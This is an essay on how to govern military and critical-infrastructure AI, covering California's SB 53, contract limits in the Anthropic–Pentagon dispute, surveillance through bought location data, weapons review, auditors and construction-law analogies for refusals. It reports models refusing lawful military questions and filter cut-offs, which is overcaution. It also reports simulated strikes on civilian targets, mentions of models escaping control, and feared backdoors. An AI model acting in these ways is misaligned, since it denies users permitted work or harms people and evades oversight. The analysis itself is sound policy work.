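California has gone further for some AI workers with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The act applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold only the largest projects reach. Such a company may not punish a covered employee for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but she does not have to be right. She can report to the state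 attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate.

If the company then dismisses her and she shows that the report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report.

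The act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who discovers a danger outside her job may not qualify. The act defines a catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars in property damage. It would also have to happen in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The definition excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so an engineer who fears that the Department of War will lawfully use an unreliable model to select targets gets little help from this part of the act.

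SB 53 also protects people who report a danger, but not those who decline to work on it. Other California law protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, but that protection does not help if the dangerous work is legal.

The act would probably not protect the grid engineer, even if she worked in California for a company large enough to be covered. A model that blacks out a hospital by misreading a sensor is dangerous, but it is not attacking anyone or escaping control, and no law forbids the agency's change. If she sent her confidential results to the agency without permission, she would be relying on the judgment of her profession, whose code her employer may never have agreed to respect.

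## The view that legislatures and independent bodies should set the limits

The grid's 5,000-home limit currently depends on a contract between the electricity agency and its suppliers, and on one engineer's willingness to object. Residents take no part in negotiating the contract and probably cannot see it. A legislature could instead require a human operator to approve any disconnection above a certain size. The rule would apply to whatever software the agency bought, from any supplier, and would stay in force when the government changed.

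A week before the dispute over Claude came to a head, Rozenshtein (2026) proposed a similar solution in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*. He thought Anthropic could set conditions and the department could buy elsewhere, but neither should write the country's rules for military AI. He asked readers who sided with Anthropic to imagine an administration in 2029 that wanted to drop xAI because the company refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Many of them would then want the government to prevail. If people's answer depends on which company is refusing and who is president, they need another way to decide, and Rozenshtein proposes a vote in Congress.

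### Regulation by contract

In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the United States has instead drifted into "regulation by contract". Tillipman objects that agencies and suppliers now settle questions about surveillance and lethal force in agreements that bind only those who sign them. Anthropic's two limits applied only to Claude, so the department could avoid them by using another company's model.

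The public usually cannot read these agreements either. OpenAI published some passages of its contract with the department but not the whole text, and did not say what kind of contract it was. Within days it changed the terms on surveillance, after hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter and some users boycotted its products. The new terms may well be better, but no legislature or court asked for them. A company under different commercial pressure could loosen its terms just as quickly.

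Contracts are also hard to enforce against a government. Under the ordinary US rules, a contractor that disputes an agency's actions must usually keep working and claim money later. Many AI deals appear to be *other transactions*, flexible agreements that fall outside those rules and give the supplier only the remedies it has negotiated. A developer may have a right to withdraw its model, but by the time it does, the agency has already used the model in the way the developer objected to. Tillipman doubts that the right would survive in wartime, because the Washington Post reported that the government was prepared to use its legal powers to keep Claude running until it had a replacement. The people the agency has watched are not parties to the contract, so they normally cannot enforce it.

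However, a large buyer's terms can become something like general law. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes that the department buys more technology than any other part of the federal government, so its requirements can spread well beyond military systems. After Hegseth's memorandum on "any lawful use", the General Services Administration drafted a clause that would extend the idea to civilian agencies. The clause would forbid an AI system from refusing to produce data or analysis because of its supplier's discretionary policies, and this would cover trained refusals as well as written limits. It was still a draft when Tillipman described it in March 2026. If the administration adopts it, the rule will apply across the federal government without a vote in Congress.

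Contracts do have advantages. Anthropic's limits protected people for about a year while no statute did, and two parties can revise a contract much faster than Congress can revise a law. A government could also use its bargaining power to learn more about what it is buying. Tillipman (2026) concludes that the argument over red lines has distracted people from a worse problem, the government's failure to obtain enough transparency, audit rights and safeguards when it buys AI through commercial channels.

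### Buying the movements of a crowd

Amodei's claim that the law has not caught up with AI is easier to judge from an example. Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), described the trade in phone-location data to the D.C. Circuit in a brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Suppose an agency wants to know who attended a protest:

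1. A woman installs a weather app. It contains code from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information, and it sends the broker her phone's location throughout the day. One broker, X-Mode, collected data in this way from a weather app and from Muslim prayer and dating apps, and sold it to US military customers.
2. The agency buys the trails of thousands of phones, without names or numbers attached.
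3. An analyst draws a shape on a map around the square where the protest took place and gets a list of the phones that were there. US Special Operations Command has bought a tool that can do this and can then follow each phone to see where else it has been.
4. An AI model works out whose phones they are. If a phone spends its nights at one house and its weekdays at one school, it probably belongs to a teacher who lives in the house.
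5. The model adds web-browsing records and social media posts, writes a profile of each person, and repeats the work for every protest in the country.

Before AI, nobody could afford to do the fourth step for a whole crowd.

The law barely addresses the second step. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena before they demand certain records from communications companies, but it does not mention data brokers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which governs spying inside the United States, does not explicitly cover purchases, and the department maintains that they fall outside it. A 2016 department manual counts information as "publicly available" if anyone can buy it.

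The remaining possible limit is the Constitution. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police need a warrant to obtain seven days of a person's phone-location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the department, calls that decision "narrow" and says it does not address purchases. By January 2021 the agency had been buying location data from phones in the United States for two and a half years, and its staff needed only internal approval to search it. The ACLU and CDT dispute this reading of *Carpenter*, and a court might reject it, but the agency can act on it in the meantime. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the agency could use a model for all five steps.

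Even the office that oversees the intelligence agencies acknowledged in 2022 that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, but that smartphones and similar inventions had produced the same result.

The limits that developers negotiated might not have closed the gap. OpenAI's added terms cover personal data bought from commercial sources, but only if the department uses the system for surveillance "intentionally". The ACLU and CDT describe how agencies have exploited that word in older rules by buying a worldwide dataset, knowing that it will include Americans, and then treating the Americans' records as collected by accident. Anthropic's limit may also have been incomplete. According to reporting the two groups cite, the company did not object to Claude being used on information collected under FISA. One part of that act lets agencies spy without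 a warrant on foreigners abroad, and in practice they also collect the messages of Americans who write to any of nearly 300,000 targets.

A statute could stop the scheme at the second step, whichever model the agency used, or if it used none. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it.

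### How the department reviews an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense already has a detailed procedure for autonomous weapons, but it wrote that procedure for itself. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, revised a policy that dates from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only the targets an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but if the operator chooses only a type of tank and the weapon finds examples, the weapon is autonomous.

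A new weapon goes through these steps:

1. The branch of the department that proposes the weapon works out whether it is autonomous and whether an exemption applies. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. So are some defensive systems that an operator supervises, such as one that protects a crewed ship by shooting down incoming missiles.
2. Before formal development, three officials must approve the design: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that commanders will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intends, or else break off the attack or ask for instructions. Lawyers make a preliminary review.
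3. The department tests the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to deceive it.
4. Before anyone uses the weapon in operations, three officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition taking the place of the one for research. They look at the test results and the operators' training, and check that programmers can quickly correct behaviour nobody intended. Lawyers review the weapon a second time.
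5. If the algorithms, the targets or the surroundings later change substantially, the weapon needs both approvals again.

This is a more thorough check than any AI developer's usage policy provides, and the officials can stop a weapon. But they all belong to the organisation that wants the weapon. In 2026 the under secretary for research and engineering was Emil Michael, who was also demanding that Anthropic drop its limit on autonomous weapons. Michael may have judged each weapon fairly, but he was not an independent examiner.

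The procedure has other gaps. The deputy secretary can waive it in cases of "urgent military need", and the directive does not apply to cyber weapons at all. A department spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or perhaps the exemptions covered nearly every weapon proposed. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the 2023 revision clarified the process without adding major new limits.

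People also often misunderstand what the directive requires. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the revision, pointed out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop" (a person who approves each attack). The 2023 text does not use that phrase either. The senior review also does not cover much of what language models now do. The Washington Post reported that Claude, inside a Palantir system, was proposing targets for US forces in Iran. As long as an officer chooses from the proposed targets, the weapon that carries out the attack is at most semi-autonomous, and no senior official has to approve the arrangement in advance.

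The department can also change its own policies without asking anyone outside the executive. In April 2026 it revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing the change. The new text envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, but this describes present practice and does not commit the department to keeping it. In June a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the same report. That deadline fell in early September. In *The Pentagon’s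 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) had argued in July for updating the definitions because people could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was.

### Congress moves more slowly than the department

Congress has so far asked mainly for information. The defence act for 2024 requires the department to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires the department to report yearly on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026 that Congress had not decided which uses of AI the military may pursue.

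The obvious place for Congress to make such a decision is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets policy for the department. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 act on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate a final text. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total spending and the conflict with Iran. Congress also had to pass a funding bill by 11 December to avoid a government shutdown, which left few working days for either bill.

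A separate Senate bill deals with incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon. It had not become law when The Vanguard USA mentioned it in October 2026. Legislators would learn from such reports what goes wrong in use, which neither the developer nor the Pentagon has much reason to publicise. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and they have promised to examine the Pentagon's contracts closely.

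The department did not wait, and on 28 September Hegseth ordered lawyers to finish their reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Two days later he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply the armed forces with robotic weapons, the first new command since 2019 according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that by 2 December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing the command.

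Supporters of this view have to concede that weapons may be developed faster than Congress can write rules for them. But Congress can act without understanding every model. It can forbid a purchase, as the House voted to do in 2024, or require a named official to approve a use and answer for it. It could turn Directive 3000.09 into a statute with very little drafting, and the Defense Department would then need its approval to weaken the policy. Congress can also set an expiry date for a rule it expects to become outdated, as it has done with parts of FISA.

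People who want Congress to decide because they expect it to agree with them may be disappointed. Rozenshtein suggests that autonomous weapons might reduce casualties in some circumstances, and that intelligence agencies might need AI to find real threats in public information. If such arguments persuaded Congress, it could authorise the two uses that Anthropic refused. Supporters of this view would have to accept that decision as legitimate, though they could campaign to reverse it.

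### Outside auditors and evaluators

Someone also has to check whether developers and clients follow the rules, and an outsider may be able to do this better than either of them. In the grid case, an evaluator who had promised both sides confidentiality could study the engineer's simulations and count how often human operators make comparable mistakes. The usefulness of this check would depend largely on who chooses the evaluator and what happens after an unfavorable report.

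Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual audits. An annual audit suits a developer's procedures better than its models, because a company may release several models between audits. An audit report also cannot stop anything unless a regulator, a court or the company's own managers act on it.

California legislators introduced two bills on AI oversight in 2025, but neither became law that year. SB 813, as introduced, would have had the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have chosen whether to apply, and a certificate would have helped them defend against some lawsuits. A certifying body could have refused or withdrawn its certificate, but the developer could still have sold the model without one. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct, but it would not have let auditors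 block a release.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. An embedded evaluator might notice a problem while a model is still in training, months before an annual audit would. But a pledge gives an evaluator no legal power. The company must agree to let each evaluator in, and it can ignore the evaluator's advice or end the arrangement unless it has bound itself not to. Outside audits under the accord that AI companies signed at the White House that month are also voluntary.

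The officials who review autonomous weapons can stop a project, but they are not independent. Evaluators inside a developer may be independent, but they lack that power. Some older industries have an independent body that can stop work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, licenses reactors and can order an operator to shut one down. Its members serve fixed terms, but President Trump dismissed one of them in 2025, so fixed terms protect members from the government less than they appear to.

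Auditors who avoid political pressure may still depend on the companies they examine, because a firm that pays for its own audit can hire someone more lenient next time. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal standard, and the factories began to pollute less.

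A state could assign AI auditors in the same way and pay them from a levy on developers. Their work would be harder to check, though, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe enough to run a power grid, whereas an inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney again. Relatively few people are qualified to make that judgement, and many of them have worked for a leading developer or hope to.

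### Classified work

Secrecy is the most serious difficulty for this view, because a legislature cannot debate a use it has not heard of, and most auditors cannot enter a classified network. The ACLU and CDT point to the bulk collection of phone records and to the warrantless wiretapping that the National Security Agency began soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Government lawyers had approved the wiretapping in secret. Even people who find public evidence that an agency spied on them may get no ruling, because the government can argue that the court must dismiss the case to protect state secrets.

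Some outsiders see classified work. The intelligence committees in Congress receive secret briefings, and each large department has an inspector general who can investigate it. The government could also give security clearances to independent evaluators, as it has to some of OpenAI's staff. These people can find a breach but may not be free to tell anyone outside, so they are a weaker check than a court sitting in public.

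Much of what the public cannot see is not classified. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 is unclassified, but the department chose not to release it, and OpenAI's full contract is also unpublished. Congress could order the department to publish documents like these without exposing any operation.

A statute also gives officials a stronger reason for caution than a contract does, even when they work in secret. Unauthorised electronic surveillance is a crime under FISA, and an official who orders it may have to defend himself years later, under a government run by his opponents. If he breaks a supplier's usage policy, he risks little more than losing the supplier.

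## When a refusal on safety grounds is well founded

Construction clients were giving contractors dangerous instructions long before language models existed, and lawyers have written detailed rules about how a contractor may respond. Because the contractor may be wrong, the rules require it to give reasons, and they specify whether work continues while someone considers them.

### Objecting to a change in a construction contract

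FIDIC, an international federation of consulting engineers, publishes standard contracts for large building projects. Its Red Book is for projects that the client has mostly designed. The client appoints an "Engineer", usually a consulting firm, to run the contract. Until the client takes over the finished works, the Engineer can order a *variation* (any change to the works), and the contractor must carry it out unless it promptly objects.

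FIDIC's 1999 Red Book let the contractor object to a variation on only one ground, that it could not readily obtain the goods it needed. The Yellow Book of the same year, for projects that the contractor designs, also let the contractor object that a variation would make the works less safe or less suitable. The drafters apparently thought that whoever designed the works could judge their safety. An AI developer designs its own model, so the Yellow Book is the closer comparison.

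In 2017, FIDIC lengthened the Red Book's list of grounds on which a contractor may object to a change. According to a presentation from Development Asia, one new ground is that the change would make it harder for the contractor to meet its health, safety and environmental obligations. The contractor may also object that nobody could have foreseen the new work from the original specification. It must support any objection with details. The Engineer then cancels, changes or confirms the order, and if the Engineer confirms it, the contractor must do the work.

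A separate clause covers instructions that the Engineer has not labelled as variations. A contractor that thinks such an instruction is unlawful, technically impossible or likely to reduce safety must object before starting on it. If the Engineer does not answer within seven days, the instruction lapses. Howard Kennedy's *FIDIC 2017 Books Clause 3 The Engineer* calls the contractor's new right under this clause a significant change.

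The client pays the Engineer, which is a weakness. The 2017 edition requires the Engineer to be neutral when deciding claims for time or money, but not when answering a safety objection. A contractor that loses its objection can still claim time or money afterwards. According to Fenwick Elliott's *Changes to the Claims provisions in the 2017 FIDIC Red Book*, the 2017 claims procedure has more deadlines than the 1999 one, though the Engineer must now point out when a party has missed one. An unresolved claim goes to a dispute board, which normally has 84 days to decide, and then perhaps to arbitration. By then the contractor may have finished the work it objected to.

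Taylor Wessing (2021) points out that the 2017 contracts can also require the contractor to compensate the client if the works are unfit for their purpose. A contractor with this liability has a financial reason to object to a bad change, so the client has some reason to believe the objection.

### Duties that a client cannot waive

*The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* give clients, designers and contractors in Britain separate safety duties. Because these duties are law, a client cannot release the others from them by contract. According to JNP Group's summary, *Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015*, the client must allow enough time and money for safe work and give every designer and contractor the project information they need as soon as practicable.

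Designers and contractors must not start work until they are satisfied that the client knows its own duties. This condition is modest because a client can know its duties and still neglect them. Designers and contractors also must not accept a job unless they have the skills and experience to do it safely, and anyone who works under another person's control must report whatever is likely to endanger people. Designers must also remove foreseeable risks as far as reasonably practicable, reduce any that remain, and pass on information about the remaining risks with the design.

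*Designers*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), counts commercial clients as designers if they get actively involved in the design work. On the same principle, a department that told a developer which safeguards to train out of a model would take on some of the designer's duties, and could no longer leave safety to the developer alone.

### Proceed now and claim later

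The US federal rules favour the client more. Under the standard Changes clause for goods made specially for the government, the official in charge of the contract (the *contracting officer*) can order changes within the contract's general scope. The contractor has to make the change, but it can ask, usually within 30 days, for more time or money. The clause does not mention safety.

If the two sides cannot agree on the price of a change, the Disputes clause applies. SamSearch's *FAR 52.233* explains that the contractor has six years to submit a written claim. The contracting officer's written answer is final unless the contractor appeals or sues. Meanwhile the contractor must "proceed diligently" with the work, and Mondaq's *Contract spotlight the duty to perform during disputes* notes that this applies to commercial products too. According to Cohen Seglias' *Duty to Diligently Proceed with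 Performance*, a contractor that refuses to follow the officer's directives during a dispute has generally abandoned or repudiated the contract. A rewrite of the federal purchasing rules, reproduced in Schwabe's *Part 33* (2025), kept the duty to proceed under a new number.

A contractor's duty to keep working during a dispute ordinarily covers disputes that a contract clause can resolve. *33.213 Obligation to continue performance* allows agencies to extend this duty to any dispute relating to the contract. *Subpart 1833.2—Disputes and Appeals* requires NASA to impose the broader duty whenever continued work is vital to national security or public health. Contractors may therefore be least free to stop work when mistakes would be especially harmful.

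A developer need not carry out a government order that falls outside the contract's general scope, which courts call a *cardinal change*. Under the standard terms for commercial products, any change to the contract requires both sides to agree in writing. A developer that sells on those terms can turn down a new use, although it must keep supplying what it has already promised.

FIDIC and the federal rules both put disputes on record. The objector must give notice, with reasons, to a particular person, and someone with the authority to decide must answer. The British regulations are less strict about form, but they also require people to report dangers, and the client must keep a safety file on most projects. The rules differ on whether work continues during the dispute. A federal contractor keeps working, a FIDIC contractor may be able to hold off for a week, and a British designer does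 not start. Continuing is sensible if the contractor can only lose money, since the government can repay it with interest, but it is much harder to defend when the dispute is about whether the work will kill someone.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Some industries require evidence of safety before anyone operates a system. A *safety case* is an argument that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Its writers divide one main claim into smaller claims and support each with evidence.

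For the grid model, the main claim might be that it can switch power without the 5,000-home limit at no greater risk than a human operator. That would depend on several smaller claims:

- The model notices when a sensor is failing.
- If it misreads a sensor, something else stops it before it cuts off a hospital.
- The simulated storms resemble real ones.
- Human operators make comparable mistakes at least as often.

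The engineer's results count against the first two claims. The model blacked out the hospital's district in 3 of 200 storms, or 1.5 per cent. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.3 per cent. Nobody has evidence for the last claim. The safety case fails for now, even though no one has shown that the model is worse than people.

The organisation that will run a system often writes its safety case, and a regulator accepts or rejects it. After explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require every offshore operator to write a safety case and get it accepted by the Health and Safety Executive. In defence, a contractor may write the case for a ministry to accept.

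Accepting a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that BAE Systems, which had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open. The Ministry of Defence's project team and its independent adviser let the work through anyway. The people involved had widely assumed that an aircraft that had flown for thirty years must be safe.

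Under FIDIC the contractor has to show that a change is unsafe, whereas a safety case requires whoever wants to operate the system to show that it is safe. When the evidence is thin, the side that has to prove its case will lose. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, Thiokol's engineers felt that NASA wanted them to prove the shuttle unfit to fly, which they could not do.

If clients always had to prove safety, a developer could block any new use by calling the evidence insufficient. A client should not need a safety case to have a model draft letters. But if a mistake could kill people who are not party to the contract, the client should have to show that the system is fit for the job, and the developer should give the client the test results and technical help needed to attempt this.

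### Language models in military tests

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had language models direct a simulated air war. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing from a list of 30 moves that included strikes on a hospital and a refugee camp. Over 30 simulations per model, LLaMA-3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth. Developers have since released much stronger models, and a real targeting system might not include hospitals among its options.

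These failures probably did not come from ignorance of the law. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about US military rules on the law of war, the use of force and ethics. GPT-4o scored 95.4 per cent. A model can evidently pick the right rule from three options in one test and order an unlawful strike in another, so a client should not accept exam results as proof that a model is fit for targeting.

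*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine newer models' recommendations complied with the law of armed conflict in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, complying with 92 per cent of the legal constraints. A small Llama model that can run on a laptop scored 31 per cent, and only 7.5 per cent after the researchers compressed it further. A client or intermediary may compress a model this way to fit it onto a device, and the developer's tests of the full version would then reveal little about the version in use. However, the three models that did the grading were also among the nine tested.

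In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied escalation by having three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. No model ever chose to give way or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them, but it could escalate abruptly when there was a deadline, and won three-quarters of those games. A developer that tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious.

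*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, varying the country and sometimes the wording. It asked every question five times with the options in random order, collecting about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. More consistent models were not necessarily more restrained, since Gemini, the most consistent, also chose nuclear use most often, though in under 2 per cent of its answers.

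Current models also struggle with planning. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, packets of documents about ten invented crises and asked them to write the analysis with which a military staff begins a plan. Experts had drawn up 1,257 requirements, and the best model met 62 per cent of them. Across the main group of models, the briefs included 58 per cent of the points stated outright in one document but only 33 per cent of those the models had to infer. Most failures were omissions, which is worrying if an officer is expected to catch a model's mistakes, because there may be no wrong sentence to notice.

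Neither Jensen and colleagues nor Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had people do the same tasks, so their results don't show whether a human staff would do better. A staff takes a week or more to write one of these briefs. Scale AI, which took part in both studies, also works on planning software for the US military, so it has a commercial interest in how people test it.

The same studies support the department's complaint about unpredictable refusals. Johns and colleagues found that refusals were rare, but some models declined lawful questions, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered a filter. In the planning test, a content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs mid-sentence with no message. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude Opus 4.6 and still complied with the law less often. A trained refusal is therefore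 poor evidence that a request was dangerous.

### What each side can find out

A developer can see how a model fails across many customers, and can test how it handles deadlines, missing information or repeated questions. A client knows what its operations require, what its officers do with the model's answers, and how well they manage without it. But even careful tests by a client of how well a model summarises reports would not show whether it can choose targets.

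Jensen and colleagues recommend evaluating each system as its users have set it up, with its own instructions, documents and tools. The developer may not be able to do this in classified work. All the studies above used publicly available models, so they cannot show that a particular military system is unfit, but they give a developer good reason to ask for evidence before it lets a model select targets.

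On this evidence, Amodei's doubts about autonomous weapons were reasonable. But he gave no test results in his public statement, and a FIDIC engineer would have asked for them. He may have shared them with the department privately. The department would also have needed its own results from testing the model on this particular job. This kind of procedure would do little to resolve the dispute over surveillance, which was not mainly about errors.

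### An instruction to remove human approval

Suppose an air force uses a model to search drone footage for mobile rocket launchers. An officer must approve each target, which takes about six minutes, but launchers often drive away within five. The office that runs the programme instructs the developer to let the system attack without approval. The office's contract with the developer has an objection procedure like FIDIC's.

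Before doing any work on the change, the developer sends a written notice to the programme office and its legal officer. The developer refuses on one ground, that the model cannot distinguish launchers from civilian lorries well enough to operate without human approval. The developer also promises to keep supplying the system with the human approval step in place in the meantime.

The developer attaches its test results. The model mistakes 2 per cent of civilian lorries for launchers in daylight and 9 per cent at dusk, and its confidence scores are just as high when it is wrong. The air force then produces figures that the developer has never seen. Officers rejected 60 of the last 1,500 targets the model proposed, and a later review found that 45 of the 60 were civilian vehicles and 15 were launchers. If the system had not needed the officers' approval, it would have attacked the 45 civilian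 vehicles. It could also have hit the 15 launchers and another 200 that escaped during the wait for approval, some of which later fired on towns.

The developer is in no position to weigh those deaths against each other. *Law at the Speed of AI* allows software to inform judgments about who is a lawful target and how much civilian harm is proportionate, but leaves those judgments to the commander and the legal officer. This also counts against the programme office's instruction, which would remove the officer who now checks each target.

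A panel that includes neither the developer nor the programme office should decide, and give written reasons. Under Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, a change like this would probably need senior approval anyway. The panel could cancel the instruction, confirm it or change it. It might look for a faster way to get approval, or allow unapproved attacks only in an area closed to civilian traffic.

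It could also order a trial of a restricted or improved system, in which the system would record what it would have attacked while officers still made the decisions. Suppose the panel will accept at most one civilian vehicle in 1,000 attacks. The present system's rate is far higher, at 45 in 1,500, or 3 per cent. If the new system's error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct decisions in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For an error rate of one in 1,000, that chance falls below 5 per cent only after about 3,000 decisions. A month with 300 targets and no mistakes would rule out only error rates above about 1 per cent. Even 3,000 correct decisions would be weak evidence of how the system would perform if the enemy then started disguising launchers as lorries.

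Human approval stays in place until the panel answers. In an emergency the panel might answer within hours, but any permission it gives that quickly should expire soon.

If the panel confirms the original instruction without addressing the figures, the refusal is well founded, because the developer has identified a specific failure and given evidence of it that nobody has answered. The developer should refuse only this change, continue the rest of its work, and leave its results with the air force for any supplier that takes over.

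The refusal is harder to justify if the panel accepts the figures but concludes that the launchers would have killed more people than the mistakes. The developer then has no technical fact to add. It can still decline to take part on grounds of conscience, but it should say that this is the reason. The same is true if a later trial meets the panel's standard and the developer still refuses.

A well-founded refusal can also be a breach of contract. If the developer had accepted something like the federal Changes and Disputes clauses, it might have to make the change or pay for refusing, because a court would consider what it had promised as well as the safety of the lorries.

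### Where the comparison with building fails

A builder always hears about a change because the client needs the builder to pour the concrete. But a client with a general-purpose model can often begin a new use by typing a different prompt, without the developer's help. The developer in the example had a chance to object only because the air force needed it to alter the software.

A contractor can resist an order outside the scope of its contract, but an "all lawful uses" clause puts almost everything within scope. Such a clause also cannot serve as the stated use in a safety case, because nobody can test a model for every lawful purpose.

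Structural engineers also have agreed methods for calculating loads and safety margins, which AI developers lack. A finished bridge stays much the same for decades, but a developer may replace a model within months, and someone then has to check whether the old evidence still applies.

A contract could address part of the problem by requiring the client to give notice before starting a new kind of use that could kill people. In Britain, construction clients already have to tell designers what they know about a project. For secret work, the notice could go to an evaluator with a security clearance and describe the task without naming the operation. An air force can disclose that it wants a model to attack launchers without approval and still keep the location secret.

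## Whether limits on use hold after the system is delivered

A client that has promised to give notice of a new use may break the promise, and the developer may have no way of finding out. To enforce a limit the client will not respect, the developer has to be able to see what the client is doing and stop it. The developer can write the limit into the contract, train the model to refuse, run automatic filters, keep the model on its own computers, put its own staff on the project, or withdraw the service. These measures are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, though most depend on who controls the computers.

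### Contract terms and the evidence about Claude

A contract term that limits use gives the developer grounds to complain, sue or end the supply once somebody else has told it about a breach, but it does not let the developer detect or stop one. Many clients comply anyway, partly because a breach may become known later.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's two limits on the Department of War's use of Claude "purely contractual". Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, so if an Anthropic executive did ask Palantir about the raid in Venezuela, asking was probably the only way to learn how the department had used Claude.

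Emil Michael's memo of 2 March 2026 described a supplier with much more control. He warned that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, that Claude might "drift" (get worse as Anthropic introduced new data), and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, replied in court declarations that the company has no access to a model once it is deployed. They said the model cannot drift because it is static, and that the department decides when to install a replacement.

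The government submitted no evidence against these declarations, and it did not claim that the department's audit of its existing Anthropic software had found any wrongdoing. In its later briefs, it dropped its argument about the danger of a shutdown during an operation and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that a future model might contain a hard-to-detect change.

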